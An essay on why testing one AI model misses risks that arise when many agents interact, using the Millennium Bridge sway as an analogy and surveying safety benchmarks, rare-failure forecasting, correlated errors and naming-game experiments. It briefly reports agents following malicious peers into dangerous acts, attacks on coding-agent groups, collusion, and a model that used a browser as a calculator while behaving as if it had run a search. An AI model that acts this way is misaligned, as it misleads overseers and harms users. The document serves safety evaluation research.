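# Testing one AI model for risks that appear only when many agents interact

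## Effects that appear only with enough agents: the footbridge example and the basic terms

Companies that build AI models test each new model before they release it. Usually they give one running copy a task, such as repairing a program or answering questions about chemistry, and score what it does. After release, thousands of copies of the same model may run at once. Besides answering questions, many of them send messages, edit files, spend money and start other programs. They interact with one another, and with copies of other companies' models, in markets, on websites and in shared code repositories. Some outcomes, such as a price spiral or a mistake that spreads from one copy to another, require several copies to interact, so a test of one copy working alone cannot reveal them.

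How much can a test of one model establish about group outcomes, and what can replace watching the whole group? Structural engineers had to answer a similar question about people on bridges after a crowd made a new London footbridge sway in June 2000. They measured the effect carefully, so we can use the case to give fairly exact meanings to words that people often use loosely when discussing AI agents.

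### The opening of the Millennium Bridge

The London Millennium Bridge is a 333-metre suspension footbridge over the Thames, with three spans. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, describes its opening. Up to 100,000 people crossed on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 on the bridge at once. When large groups were crossing, the deck moved sideways much more than the designers had expected, though its vertical movement matched their predictions. The sideways movement died down whenever the crowd thinned or people stopped walking. At its worst, many pedestrians had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The bridge closed on 12 June. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005) reports that the closure lasted 18 months and the repair cost 7 million dollars.

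The people on the footbridge were just walking. Someone crossing alone would have felt nothing odd, and an engineer studying that person on a still deck would have found nothing unusual.

Crowds had made bridges sway before the London case. A crowd of 300 to 400 had made a German footbridge sway strongly in 1972, and demonstrators had done the same to the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, in 1975. Few practising engineers knew of these events. In *The London Millennium Footbridge*, Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) concluded that enough people could cause this swaying on any bridge with a natural sideways frequency below about 1.3 cycles per second, and that the London bridge's novel design was not to blame.

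### How ordinary walking adds up to a sway

A bridge pushed sideways swings back and forth until friction in its materials and joints has drained the energy. Engineers call this energy loss damping and express it as a coefficient, c0, the resisting force per unit of sideways speed. A bridge with a large c0 comes to rest quickly.

A person walking on a floor that moves sideways has to adjust to keep their balance. In Arup's tests, the average sideways force from a walker was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity V, so F = K × V, where K is a constant. This force pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the swing. Ordinary damping is also proportional to velocity but acts in the opposite direction. Each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping, and the engineers described pedestrians as "negative dampers".

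Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write the total damping of an occupied bridge as

c_T = c0 + N × σ̄

where N is the number of walkers and σ̄ (sigma-bar) is the average contribution of one walker, a negative number under most conditions. The total reaches zero at

N_crit = −c0 / σ̄

Any sway dies out when there are fewer than N_crit walkers, though each extra person makes it die out more slowly. When there are more than N_crit, a sway grows because walkers push harder on the deck as it moves faster, which makes it move faster still. The sway stops growing when people can no longer walk normally.

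The condition does not depend on the size of the sway. Low and Burnton explain in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* that if the sway doubles, the energy that damping removes and the energy that walkers supply both quadruple, so the balance between them does not change. For a given bridge, the number of people walking on it determines whether the sway grows.

A steel footbridge at Singapore's Changi Airport, which opened in 2002, supplies numbers for a full calculation. Brownjohn, Fok and colleagues (2004), in *Long Span Steel Pedestrian Bridge at Singapore Changi Airport*, took the formula that Arup had derived after London:

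N = 8π f ζ m / k

Here f is the frequency of the sway, 0.891 cycles per second, and ζ is the damping ratio, 0.0043, or 0.43% of the damping that would stop the bridge from swinging at all. The mass that takes part in the sway, m, is 453,000 kilograms. The force coefficient of a walker, k, is about 300 newton-seconds per metre, based on the London tests. The numerator is about 43,600, and dividing it by 300 gives 145 people.

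The first formula gives the same answer and shows more clearly how the damping falls as walkers are added. The bridge's own damping, c0, is about 21,800 newton-seconds per metre. A walker at mid-span, where the deck moves most, cancels 300 of that, but people spread along the whole deck cancel an average of 150 each. So 100 walkers cancel 15,000 and leave about 6,800. At 145 walkers almost no damping remains, and at 150 the total is just below zero.

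Before anyone measured the finished bridge, the consultant had assumed a damping ratio of 0.7%. With the design values, the formula gave a limit of 247 people, above the daily maximum of 200 that the consultant expected on the bridge. With the measured damping, a crowd of 200 was no longer safe. Both calculations used the same coefficient for the walkers, and nearly all of the difference came from a wrong guess about the structure.

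Brownjohn and colleagues also ran the check in the loading code then in use in Singapore, which is based on one ideal pedestrian crossing the bridge. The predicted vertical acceleration was 0.102 metres per second squared, well below the limit of 0.48. The code had no loading model for sideways motion, and passing the check did not show what would happen with 150 people on the bridge.

### How the engineers established the number

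Arup began with laboratory tests at Imperial College London and Southampton University, in which people walked over moving surfaces. The engineers then decided that only a crowd on the bridge itself could properly reproduce the conditions there. They ran the first crowd test in July 2000, with 100 people. Accelerometers recorded the deck's movement, and the engineers used these measurements to calculate the force that caused it. They derived the relation F = K × V from these crowd tests.

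*Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, by David Newland, a Cambridge engineer who advised the bridge's main funding body, describes the most telling test. Arup had people walk back and forth across the north span at a pace that matched the span's own sway, and gradually increased their number. The sideways acceleration rose slightly with each increase until there were 166 walkers, when it jumped sharply enough to stop the test. The span can hold perhaps 700 people.

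At Changi the crowd test came after the prediction, so it is the better check on the formula. The second part of *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport* (2004) reports that volunteers walked casually around the bridge. With all 150 walking for several minutes, the sideways vibration rose steadily. The largest movement was about a tenth of the worst in London. This result fits the predicted threshold of 145 people, but because the test ended at 150, it would also fit a threshold of 130. Still, a coefficient that engineers had measured on London walkers gave a usable warning about different people on a different bridge.

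Engineers fixed both bridges by adding damping. A tuned mass damper, a weight on springs that absorbs the motion, increased the damping of the Changi bridge's sway about fourfold, which by the formula raises the critical number to about 580. The London bridge received 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and over 50 tuned mass dampers. To check the calculation, Arup had 2,000 people walk over the repaired London bridge three times at different speeds on 30 January 2002. The measured accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits. This full-size test was possible because the engineers could assemble the largest crowd the bridge would carry and could tell it to stop.

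Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warned in Ingenia that a bridge's good record under smaller crowds is "not a guide to its future performance" once the crowd reaches the critical number, because there is no visible sign of the effect below that number. A hundred quiet days with 100 people on the Changi bridge would have been no evidence about a day with 200.

The warning applies to the sway, which people on the bridge notice, but not to the damping. Newland points out that net damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers, from the first one onwards. On the Changi figures, a small sway on the empty bridge would lose about two thirds of its size in roughly 40 seconds, and with 100 people walking the same loss would take more than two minutes. An engineer who timed the decay with 50 people on the deck, and again with 100, could work out the damping in each case, extend a straight line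 through the two values to zero, and read off the critical number without reaching it. Tests below the threshold can therefore be informative if someone knows which quantity to measure.

Low and Burnton report that in the London tests the instability did not always start as soon as the number of walkers passed the threshold. It seemed to need a trigger, possibly a gust of wind. One stable run with a large crowd is therefore weak evidence that the crowd is safe, and they advise designers to assume that a trigger will always occur.

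### A correct threshold with a doubtful explanation

Eighteen days after the opening, Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported Arup's first explanation, that pedestrians walking in step had supplied the force. In the fuller version in Ingenia, the deck first moves slightly by chance, people find it more comfortable to step in time with the movement, and their steps then combine at exactly the frequency that moves the bridge most. This explanation became a textbook example of synchronisation. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) recounts that a model in which walkers fall into step gave a critical number of pedestrians in reasonable agreement with the measured one.

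Belykh, Bocian and colleagues argue that the story has cause and effect backwards. Their mechanism needs only two people who walk as mirror images. When both put a foot down, their sideways pushes on the deck are equal and opposite, so they cancel. If the deck slides a little to the left during the step, one walker's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further over and pushes more. The pushes no longer cancel, and the leftover force points left, the way the deck is moving. Averaged over a crowd whose steps are unrelated, this is enough to produce negative damping.

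They tested the idea on three simulated crowds, adding one walker at a time up to 275. In the first model, walkers kept their own timing and could not synchronise. In the second, they could adjust their timing weakly, and in the third they had a strong tendency to fall into step. In all three, the sway began to grow rapidly when the computed total damping crossed zero. Any synchrony came afterwards and usually limited the growth. They also reviewed nearly 30 bridges and found little direct evidence of walkers in step. In the most definitive study, an estimated 20% of the crowd walked in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways motions at once, neither of which matched the average walking frequency.

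The older interpretation came partly from how people ran the simulations. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2016), in *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge*, had predicted the London threshold of about 165 walkers very well with what later became the third of those models. They held that walkers had to lock into step for the sway to become large, though they already suspected that synchrony might not have started it. They simulated a fixed crowd until the bridge's motion settled, then started again with a larger crowd. Such runs show only the final state, in which both sway and synchrony are present. Adding walkers one by one showed which came first.

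The threshold still held after the explanation changed because Arup had measured K on the crowd itself, so K already included the effect of whatever made people push with the deck, whether synchrony or balance. The explanation matters outside the range of the tests, which covered sways between 0.48 and 1.03 cycles per second. If synchrony were the cause, a bridge that sways at 0.4 cycles per second would look safe, since hardly anyone would slow down that far to match it. The 2021 analysis finds that such a bridge can still become unstable, and that a designer who relied on avoiding certain frequencies could build a dangerous one. It also finds that at some combinations of walking and bridge frequency, σ̄ is positive and walkers steady the deck.

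The 2021 account seems strong on the physics, but its evidence comes from simulations and from reports on bridges where nobody filmed the walkers' feet. Not everyone has adopted it, and *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still attributes the London sway to walkers who locked into step with the deck.

### The terms, with the bridge as a guide

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. An *agent* is an instance that takes actions, such as using tools, sending messages or spending money. A pedestrian on the footbridge corresponds to an agent, because walking affects the deck. An instance that only answers one reader's question, with no effect on any other instance, is more like someone looking at the bridge from the river bank.

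A *population* is all the agents that can affect one another, whatever model each of them runs. The 100,000 people who crossed on opening day were not a population, because those who crossed in the morning did not affect those who crossed in the evening. The 2,000 or fewer who were on the bridge together come much closer. Likewise, AI instances that never touch anything in common are separate populations of one, even if there are a million of them. Forty agents that edit the same files are a single population.

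The *shared medium* is whatever carries one agent's effect to another. On the bridge it was the deck; for AI agents it may be a market, a network or a common file store. It deserves its own term because at Changi the error that moved the estimate from 145 to 247 was almost entirely in the medium. The *critical number* is the population size at which the group's behaviour changes in kind. It depends on both the agents and the medium, so it can't be determined from a single walker or model in isolation. A *population-level behaviour* is an outcome of the group as a whole that depends on the group's size or connections, as the bridge's sway did.

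A *single-model test* is an evaluation in which one instance works on a task with no other live agents present. In the footbridge example, this could mean testing one person on an empty bridge. Testing one person on a moving platform also fits the definition and can be far more informative, because the platform supplies the motion that a crowd would have caused. How much a single-model test can reveal about a population depends a good deal on whether the testers reproduce the conditions that other agents would create.

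### Three ways in which numbers matter

More agents can mean more trouble for quite different reasons, and the reason decides which test would have caught it.

Some failures increase in number only because agents perform more tasks. If an agent wipes the wrong folder once in 100,000 tasks, a million tasks will produce about ten wiped folders, even if the agents never affect one another. A tester can study this problem with one model and enough runs to measure a rare failure. Similarly, the expected number of people who trip on a footbridge grows with the number who cross, but each of them would have tripped on an empty bridge too.

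Interaction can also have gradual effects. Agents that call the same online service make one another wait, and each new agent lengthens the wait a little. A single agent doesn't show this, but a small group does, and a trend across small groups may, with some caution, be extended to larger ones. Caution is needed because trends can change, as on the footbridge. Above about 1.8 people per square metre, walkers find it hard to move and the force they exert on the deck falls, so extending the trend from thinner crowds would overestimate the force from a packed one.

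When an effect has a threshold, the outcome barely changes as the group grows, then changes in kind once the group is large enough, as it did at 166 people on the footbridge's north span. Extrapolating from smaller groups would therefore miss the change. Testing progressively larger groups will reveal it only if the tests reach the threshold.

One system can show all of these at once. On the bridge, the damping fell gradually, the sway began only past a threshold, and a chance gust or stumble set it off. The practical danger is mistaking one for another. An investigator who treated the London sway as a rare failure would have searched the crowd for the people responsible, although no particular people had caused it.

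### Where the analogy is weak

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues extend their result to "autonomous agents", with business cycles and the hair cells of the inner ear as examples. A group can become unstable if each agent simply adds some positive feedback, even with no leader and no agreement among the agents. The critical number is harder to find for software agents than for pedestrians, and it goes out of date sooner.

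The coefficient of 300 newton-seconds per metre from the London bridge in 2000 could be applied to the Singapore bridge in 2002 because people walked in much the same way on both. But a developer can replace an AI model overnight. Every agent that runs on it then responds differently at once, and a coefficient measured on the old version may be useless. New instructions or tools could have a similar effect even if the model stays the same.

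AI agents can also talk to one another, whether to ask for help, divide up a job or pass on a bad instruction. The bridge models let walkers influence one another only through the deck, which is a fair simplification for walkers. The 2021 paper cites evidence that sight and sound alone cause little synchrony among people walking together on still ground. The effect of a message between agents, however, depends on its content, which no single average like σ̄ can capture, and messages may travel by routes nobody thought to count as part of the medium.

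The medium can also change. At Changi, cladding added during construction lowered the sway frequency from 1.05 to about 0.9 cycles per second, and the engineers had to keep measuring. Once the bridge was complete, its mass and stiffness stayed roughly constant. But a file store changes every time an agent writes a file to it, and the operator of a market or network can change its rules on any day. A critical number for such a medium applies to the state the medium was in when someone measured it.

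Finally, pedestrians limited the damage themselves, because people who cannot keep their balance stop walking. Software agents have no such safeguard unless somebody builds one in. The deck also limited the size of the crowd. Arup knew that the north span could hold perhaps 700 people and could design for that. The number of agents that may one day share a market or a code store has no comparable limit, and often nobody can count them.

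## What a test of one model can settle

Some findings from testing one instance hold for any number of agents, while others hold only for an agent working alone. Developers can often use logic and arithmetic to work out which are which before running a group of agents.

### Rules that hold for any number of agents

If an agent never deletes a file it did not create, whatever the circumstances, then ten thousand such agents never delete one another's files. Every deletion is the act of one agent in one context, and the rule covers every agent in every context, so the number of agents makes no difference. A developer who could establish such a rule would not need to watch the group for that kind of harm.

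A developer can sometimes establish that an agent will keep a rule regardless of what other agents do, because something outside the model enforces it. For example, if the operating system lets each agent delete only its own files, no agent can delete another's. The evidence is weaker for a rule that a model has only learned in training, because it comes from tests, which cover only a sample of contexts. A thousand clean runs show that the model kept the rule in a thousand situations, but other agents create new ones. An instance working alone never finds a folder where forty other agents have left unfinished work, or receives a message in which another agent claims that an administrator has lifted the restriction.

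*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes PsySafe, a benchmark in which testers gave some agents in a group a malicious personality. The unmodified agents tended to follow them. Under one attack, the group's conduct counted as dangerous in 98 to 100% of cases, even when the task itself was safe. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current models. But a test of one unmodified agent on the same safe tasks would have missed this effect, because there would have been no malicious agents to influence it.

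A tester does not always need a second agent to create such a context. They can write the false message by hand and see how the model responds, much as the footbridge engineers used a moving platform in place of a crowd. However, while a forged permission is easy to think of, the message that two agents might arrive at after fifty exchanges is hard to guess.

Even a rule that an agent always follows covers only single acts, and may not limit their combined effect. One agent may release the ages of a clinic's patients, another their postcodes and another the dates of their visits. None of them has released a name, but anyone who combines the lists may be able to identify patients. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of leak in its catalogue of risks between language models, and notes that it can occur when every model respects its own access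 limits. Similarly, a hundred trading agents can all obey a rule against selling more than 1% of a day's trading volume and still crash the price by selling on the same morning.

An agent can obey a limit on the total, which is the obvious fix, only if it can see what the others have done or if something outside the agents keeps count. A test of one model can't show whether either condition will hold after release.

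### A worked example: retries on a busy service

In a hypothetical system, a service can answer 1,000 requests a minute, and each agent starts one task a minute that needs one answer from the service. If a request fails, the agent tries again up to three times, then abandons the task. Most engineers would call this reasonable. A tester who runs one agent sees one request and one answer for each task.

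With 900 agents, the service receives 900 requests a minute and nothing fails. With 1,100 agents there are 100 requests too many. The agents that sent them try again, which crowds out other agents, which then try again as well. To find where this settles, let f be the share of requests that fail. An agent always sends a first request, and it sends a second with probability f, a third with probability f² and a fourth with probability f³. For A agents, the total demand is

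D = A × (1 + f + f² + f³)

The service answers 1,000 of these, so D × (1 − f) = 1,000. Multiplying the bracket by (1 − f) leaves 1 − f⁴, which gives

A × (1 − f⁴) = 1,000

For 1,100 agents, f⁴ is 1/11, so f is about 0.55 and D is about 2,200. A 22% increase in the number of agents has multiplied requests by about two and a half. Only 100 tasks a minute fail in the end, the same number as if no agent had retried, but more than half of all requests fail.

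This assumes that refusing a request takes the service no effort. If it instead takes a fifth of the effort of answering one, a service with 1,100 agents spends three quarters of its effort on refusals. Demand climbs to about 4,000 requests a minute, and only about 250 tasks a minute succeed. Even 900 agents can now overload the service. Nothing fails in normal running, but if a brief fault makes more than about 43% of requests fail, retries keep the service overloaded after the fault ends, and it completes about 670 tasks a minute instead of 900.

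Engineers call an overload that outlasts its cause a metastable failure, and ordinary software produced such failures long before AI agents existed. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a load of 700. Interference from another program cuts the capacity to 600, retries double the load to 1,400, and the overload continues after the full capacity returns. The paper attributes 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to metastable failures.

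Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers, opens with the advice to "back off exponentially", meaning that a program should wait longer after each failed attempt. This helps with a brief surge, but it would not relieve the service if 1,100 agents each started a new task every minute, because the delays don't reduce the number of attempts per task.

A test of one agent could have provided part of the warning. If the tester had made the service fail, the agent would have sent four requests and stopped. The calculation needs that number, along with the service's capacity and how much of that capacity it uses to refuse a request. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an engineer can combine queueing theory, simulation and an emulated service to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. So the group's behaviour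 was predictable here, but only to someone who thought to break the service during the test and knew what the agents would share.

### Rare failures that do not depend on other agents

Results from testing one model carry over to many agents for failures that don't involve other agents, such as occasionally wiping a folder. These tests are limited by the number of runs a tester can do.

If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing every run, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. At 10 million tasks a day, the model could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day on average. The tester would need about 30 million clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that it fails at most once a day on average.

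The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to ensure this. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

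The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, which they regard as fixable engineering problems.

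Their method has a limit that matters more for groups of agents. The conversations come from the old model's deployment, so they cannot include the changes that many copies of the new model will make to one another's surroundings. For coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools, with a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance. But the copy of the code included no other agents making changes while the test ran.

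Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a much smaller test. A model's answers to the same query vary from one run to the next, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. The tester can estimate this probability even if every answer so far has been harmless.

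The most dangerous queries in a large deployment will have higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase tends to follow a regular pattern. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, a model that gave no harmful answers in the test would then face at least one query that draws a harmful answer about one time in 60.

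To do this with real data, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over all the combinations of test size and deployment size tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as close whether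 the truth is 1 in 200 or 1 in 5,000. Still, such a forecast is far more informative than a count of zero failures.

All these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. One cause they identify is a rare kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test set. They argue that a better forecaster cannot help if scores on common inputs are poor predictors of scores on rare ones. They instead retrain the model until the forecast fits. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main settings, a password-protection game and a grid with rare traps.

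Situations that arise only among many agents seem to me an extreme case of this problem. A single-model test includes none of them, and we can't extrapolate to them from scores on other inputs.

Other techniques measure rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correcting for the difference. It reports estimates of harmful-answer rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find nothing. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a one-in-a-million outcome becomes, for example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely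 long answers. They caution that the prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the figures do not estimate rates in real use. Both techniques measure failures on the prompts a tester supplies, so neither finds the prompts that other agents would write.

### How identical copies fail together

An average failure rate does not show how failures are spread. Suppose 1,000 instances each do one task a day, and each fails 1% of the time. On average, 10 fail. If the failures are independent, the number varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 3, and a day with 30 failures would be extraordinary. If the failures have a correlation ρ, the variance becomes

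N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of instances and p the failure rate. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32, though the average is still 10.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each handle one task a day and fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 10 copies fail each day. The same rate can also come from a shared cause that occurs on about one day in eleven and makes about 109 copies fail, with no failures on other days. A test that samples tasks from many days, one instance at a time, would measure a 1% failure rate in both cases. An operator who can repair 20 failures a day would do well in the first case and badly in the second.

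Adding more copies does not even out the daily total when failures are correlated. With a million instances and independent failures, the standard deviation is about 100 around an average of 10,000, so the daily total is almost constant. With a correlation of 0.1 between failures, the standard deviation is about 31,500.

Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they have the same weights, and often the same instructions and sources of information, so an error in any of these reaches all of them. Correlation between runs can also weaken the test. A test of 10,000 runs may consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 runs carry about as much information as 900 independent ones. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

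Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

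These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula above. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since a well-written wrong answer attracts people too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, but by more than half when it is 0.2. Some of the correlation again comes from the questions, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

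To see how such agreement affects a group, Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. A test of one model can measure how well its rankings match human judgement, but not how many applicants would get no interview from any employer.

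### Whether safe agents make a safe system

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the best-known case that safe agents need not form a safe system. It describes three kinds of group failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market. It also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures, including network effects, selection pressures and destabilising feedback. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

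The report argues that agents can come into conflict even when none of them is defective. If two owners have opposed interests, agents that are perfectly faithful to them will carry on the dispute, and aligning each agent better with its owner will not remove the opposition. The report also argues that errors that are acceptable in isolation can compound in a network.

Bisconti and colleagues describe a boundary beyond which a group becomes unstable even though every model in it is aligned. They sort risks by scale, from exchanges between two to five agents, through groups of dozens or hundreds, to whole populations. The scheme is conceptual, and they present no experiments of their own. It is also somewhat inconsistent, because they define an emergent risk as one that single-model evaluations cannot reveal, but their list for small groups includes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever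 is asking, which a tester can measure in one model with one user.

Most group failures arguably still need some individual agent to do something it shouldn't. A malicious instruction spreads only if agents obey instructions from unknown sources, and a cartel needs members willing to keep prices up. If developers could make each agent check who has authority over it, stay within its task and report trouble, many of the failures in these taxonomies would stop at the first step. Developers can test for all of these traits in a single instance of a model.

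The benchmark results that Li and colleagues collected give this reply some support. In one study, attacks on coding agents succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group under a central coordinator, so the single agent's failure rate was already about three quarters of the group's. In another study, a compromised agent tried to lead the others into harmful acts, and its success rate ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the model and the arrangement of the group. The choice of model seems to matter a lot, though the range doesn't separate its effect from that of the arrangement.

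Li and colleagues also have evidence that weakens the reply. They ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks for single agents, covering harmful requests, instructions hidden in data and pressure to meet targets. The benchmarks ranked the models in very different orders, with an agreement score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A model that resists one kind of pressure may give way to another, so it can only be called reliable against a particular pressure, and a tester has to know which pressures the group will apply.

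The retry example raises the same difficulty. An agent that retries three times has no bad disposition, and nobody would have marked it down for persistence. It would be better for the agent to slow down when a service struggles, but a developer would think to test for that only after working out what many retrying agents do to the service. I find the case for testing individual dispositions strong where people already know how the group fails, and much weaker where they don't.

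Groups can also be safer than their members. If three reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in a program, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 1 error in 1,000. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect such benefits, including greater robustness, so their list of risks cannot show whether adding agents makes a system safer on balance.

How well a group corrects its members' errors depends on whether they make different mistakes. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, and the best single model got 90.5%. The models answered separately, so the result does not rule out that discussion, or a check against the text of the law, would do better. Bisconti and colleagues warn that an AI supervisor that resembles the agents it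 monitors can have the same blind spots.

### How many benchmarks cover groups

Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Published benchmarks have since begun to change this. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026, and nine of them have risks between agents as a main target. The survey covers ten kinds of risk, and none of the others is a main target of as many benchmarks. The nine benchmarks cover collusion, fraud, leaks of private information and the spread of harmful behaviour from one agent to another. Only two of them had passed peer review by early 2026. The survey counts published benchmarks, so it does not show which tests AI companies run before a release.

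The count makes these tests seem closer to real use than they are. All nine run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and limit the agents to a fixed set of tools. Six measure only safety, so a group of agents that refused to do anything would get a good score. Li and colleagues found none that tests how one agent's failure cascades through others or the problems of long-running coordination in systems already in use.

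## Experiments that vary the number of language-model agents

Comparing one agent with a group of 24 can show that the group behaves differently, but not whether the change came with the third agent or the twentieth, or whether 1,000 agents would behave differently again. To find that out, experimenters have to run the same task with groups of many sizes. They have done this most thoroughly with a simple game in which agents try to agree on a word.

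### The naming game

Since the 1990s, researchers have used the naming game to study how a community comes to share a word when nobody is in charge of choosing it. In the version for language models, a program repeats five steps:

1. It picks two agents at random from the group.
2. It shows each agent the allowed words, in random order, and a record of that agent's own recent rounds: the word it chose, the word its partner chose, and the points it scored.
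3. Each agent chooses a word without knowing what the other will choose.
4. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the round to both records, dropping the oldest round if a record is full.

The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points. They don't mention a group, and no agent earns points for group-wide agreement. Experimenters measure time in population rounds, each with as many pairings as there are agents, so each agent plays about twice per round.

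Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents that remembered five rounds and could choose among ten letters. Each group ran on a single model, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first the pairs rarely matched, because several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter became more popular than the rest and spread to the whole group. This happened by the 15th population round with every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 also agreed, in a similar number of population rounds.

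Some letters won much more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes this reflected the preferences of individual agents. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A on their first move, and the groups consistently settled on A. In the ten-letter game, which left out A, the first choices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

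### How a group acquires a preference that its members lack

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with a fair coin toss. On the second move, agents that had just matched almost always kept their letter (99.4%), and agents that had failed to match almost always switched (97.3%). This rule treats both letters alike, so the choices stayed evenly split.

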